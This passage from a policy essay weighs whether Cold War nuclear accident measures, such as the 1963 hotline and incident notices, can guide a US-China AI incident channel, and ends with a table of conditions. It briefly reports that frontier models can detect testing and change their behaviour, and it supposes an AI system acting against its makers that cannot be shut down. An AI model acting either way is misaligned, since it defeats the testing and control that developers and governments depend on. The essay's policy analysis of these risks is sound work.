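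A harder problem is that the company may not recognise the danger. Frontier models can often detect when developers are testing them and sometimes change their behaviour in response, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. In 1979, American officers could check a false warning against satellites and radar within minutes. A developer has fewer independent ways to check a model that hides a fault, so the developer might report in good faith that nothing was wrong. One of the studies Hatz reviews recommends that companies decide in advance which events they must report, but this does not help with faults nobody has noticed.

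### Private companies and the number of parties

McNamara's *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts nuclear weapons, which governments run themselves, with AI, where private companies do most of the work on AI systems and profit may conflict with safety. Critics infer that a government could not keep a promise about systems it doesn't run.

In June 2026, the American government showed that it can control its companies. Three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the government later lifted the controls on Fable 5.

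A government can stop a product more easily than it can find out what happens inside a company. Rehman warns that important developments could happen without the government knowing. Xiao says both the United States and China have an "expertise-authority gap": the people who understand frontier AI mostly work in companies and universities, but governments have to manage a crisis. A Chinese ministry may have more power over a company than an American department does, but it also needs someone to report a failure.

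Perry World House replies that private development can help because companies publish some of their standards and testing practices. Negotiators can refer to these without revealing a secret government programme. These published practices would make an agreement easier to write, but they would not ensure that a company admitted an accident, so the critics' objection is mostly right for now. Laws that require companies to report incidents could weaken that objection, provided the reports reach someone who can warn the other country.

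The number of parties is less of a problem for a first agreement, because an incident channel needs only two governments and most leading models come from the United States and China. But companies within each country also compete with one another, which the Center for American Progress describes as a second race. A company that reports a failure may therefore worry more about a domestic competitor than about a foreign government.

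Two countries cannot remove the danger from AI projects elsewhere. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The count is old, and few of the projects could have built a frontier model, but open-weight models now let many more people start from an advanced system. By contrast, only four countries had tested nuclear weapons when the hotline opened in 1963.

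### Safety, capability and the cost of talking

Some AI safety methods would also help a rival build better models, though an accident report would help very little. Some American critics think that even talking would do the United States too much harm. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China is behind in AI and gains if everyone else slows down. They also expect China to cheat while American courts make American companies obey. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and a poor Soviet record of compliance.

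This is a serious argument against a cap on AI development, but it applies only weakly to an incident channel, which does not require either country to slow down. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former American official who wants tighter chip controls but does not think they rule out cooperation on safety. Competition has continued during the talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the strains on relations after the November summit.

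Part of the objection remains. If American law forced companies to report their failures and the United States passed these reports to China without receiving any in return, China would learn about American weaknesses and reveal none of its own. Short notices would limit what China learned, and the United States could stop sending them. But it might take years to notice the imbalance, because China's silence could also mean that it had had no serious accidents.

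Chinese officials also worry about their country's position relative to the United States. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, thinks China may see an AI deal as a disguised attempt to hold it back. Kimmel compares this to nuclear weapons, where China seems to want parity with the United States before it accepts limits. But the Soviet Union was far behind in warheads when it signed the 1963 hotline agreement, which suggests that a weaker country may still accept a modest safety measure.

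### Contact between professionals

American and Soviet naval officers met every year, and arms negotiators worked together for months at a time. American and Chinese officials have met far less to discuss AI. Their dialogues in May 2024 and September 2026 were more than two years apart. MacCarthy and Schonander say the first went badly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

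Unofficial contact is going better than official contact. Kimmel cites Concordia AI's count of 12 unofficial dialogues on AI safety between China and Western countries. According to an essay from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, many experts on both sides have similar fears about where AI is heading. But Xiao reports that direct contact between researchers has become harder, and that some worry taking part could affect their future travel.

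Former officials and outside experts also disagree about which government talks could be productive. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety to rate 12 possible topics. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the officials' doubts deserve some weight because they have seen such talks fail.

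The people who best understand an accident may not attend either kind of meeting. During the Cold War, weapons scientists worked for governments that could send them to talks, but frontier AI engineers work for companies with commercial secrets to protect. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic shared Mythos with organisations in 15 countries in spring 2026 so they could find and fix software flaws, but it included no Chinese institutions, and Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

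### The remaining objections to the nuclear comparison

The Cold War comparison is easier to defend when it is limited to narrow measures such as accident reporting. Some critics reject it altogether because a nuclear weapon has one purpose and AI has thousands. That difference matters for a ban on dangerous AI, which would have to separate dangerous uses from harmless ones, but a duty to report an accident does not depend on how many other uses the technology has.

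Rehman notes that nuclear security is mainly about controlling people, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might act against its makers. Nuclear history offers little help with controlling such a system. The 1971 duty to disarm or destroy a weapon involved in an accident relied on the owner still being able to control it. A government that has lost control of an AI system may be unable to shut it down, so it might need help as well as a way to warn others.

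Another objection is that AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Perry World House answers that armies adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement on military AI could stay useful for years. This does not cover frontier companies, which test new models long before any army uses them. Ruhl recommends measures that do not depend on what today's models can do. A general duty to warn about accidents fits that advice better than a list of dangerous abilities, which would need constant updating.

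Talks can also serve as propaganda. Kimmel accepts that either government may join them to look responsible or to have something to announce at a summit, without intending to do anything. The two governments may also agree on words they understand differently. In 2015 they promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking "with the intent" of helping their companies, but neither trusted the other to judge intent. Xi's calls for "secure and controllable" AI may partly be calls for AI free of foreign technology.

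This objection has no complete answer. Precise definitions would help, and a government would show good faith most clearly by sending a notice that embarrasses it. Critics have reason to doubt that China would do so, given its record of leaving crisis calls unanswered. Still, a government that talks partly for publicity may find it awkward to abandon a channel it has praised.

### The conditions compared

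The last column gives the confidence in the judgment about AI:

| Condition | Cold War | AI in December 2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rival expects to escape nuclear retaliation | Mostly held, and the 1972 limits on missile defences reflected it | Holds for now, but missile defence plans and hopes of a decisive AI lead weaken it | Medium |
| An accident on one side harms the other | Clearly held, and both governments believed it | Holds for cyber accidents and misreadings; catastrophic harm is disputed, and leaders rank it below losing the race | Medium |
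| Someone can recognise the dangerous event | Held for explosions and launches, but rivals could miss false alarms | Holds for some accidents on outside networks, but not reliably for failures inside companies | High |
| Governments control the technology | Held | Partly holds: governments can restrict companies but may not know about their failures | High |
| Safety can be separated from capability | Held for simple locks, less so for later ones | Holds for reporting, but only partly for testing and training methods | High |
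| The measure costs little in relative position | Held for the hotline and most notices | Holds for short incident notices, but not for limits on AI or some technical exchanges | Medium |
| Few parties need to agree | Held, with two governments | Holds for a first channel, but companies must take part and other countries can cause accidents | Medium |
| Professionals meet regularly | Held for navies and arms negotiators, but rarely for weapons engineers before the 1990s | Mostly fails for officials and company engineers, though unofficial dialogues continue | Medium |
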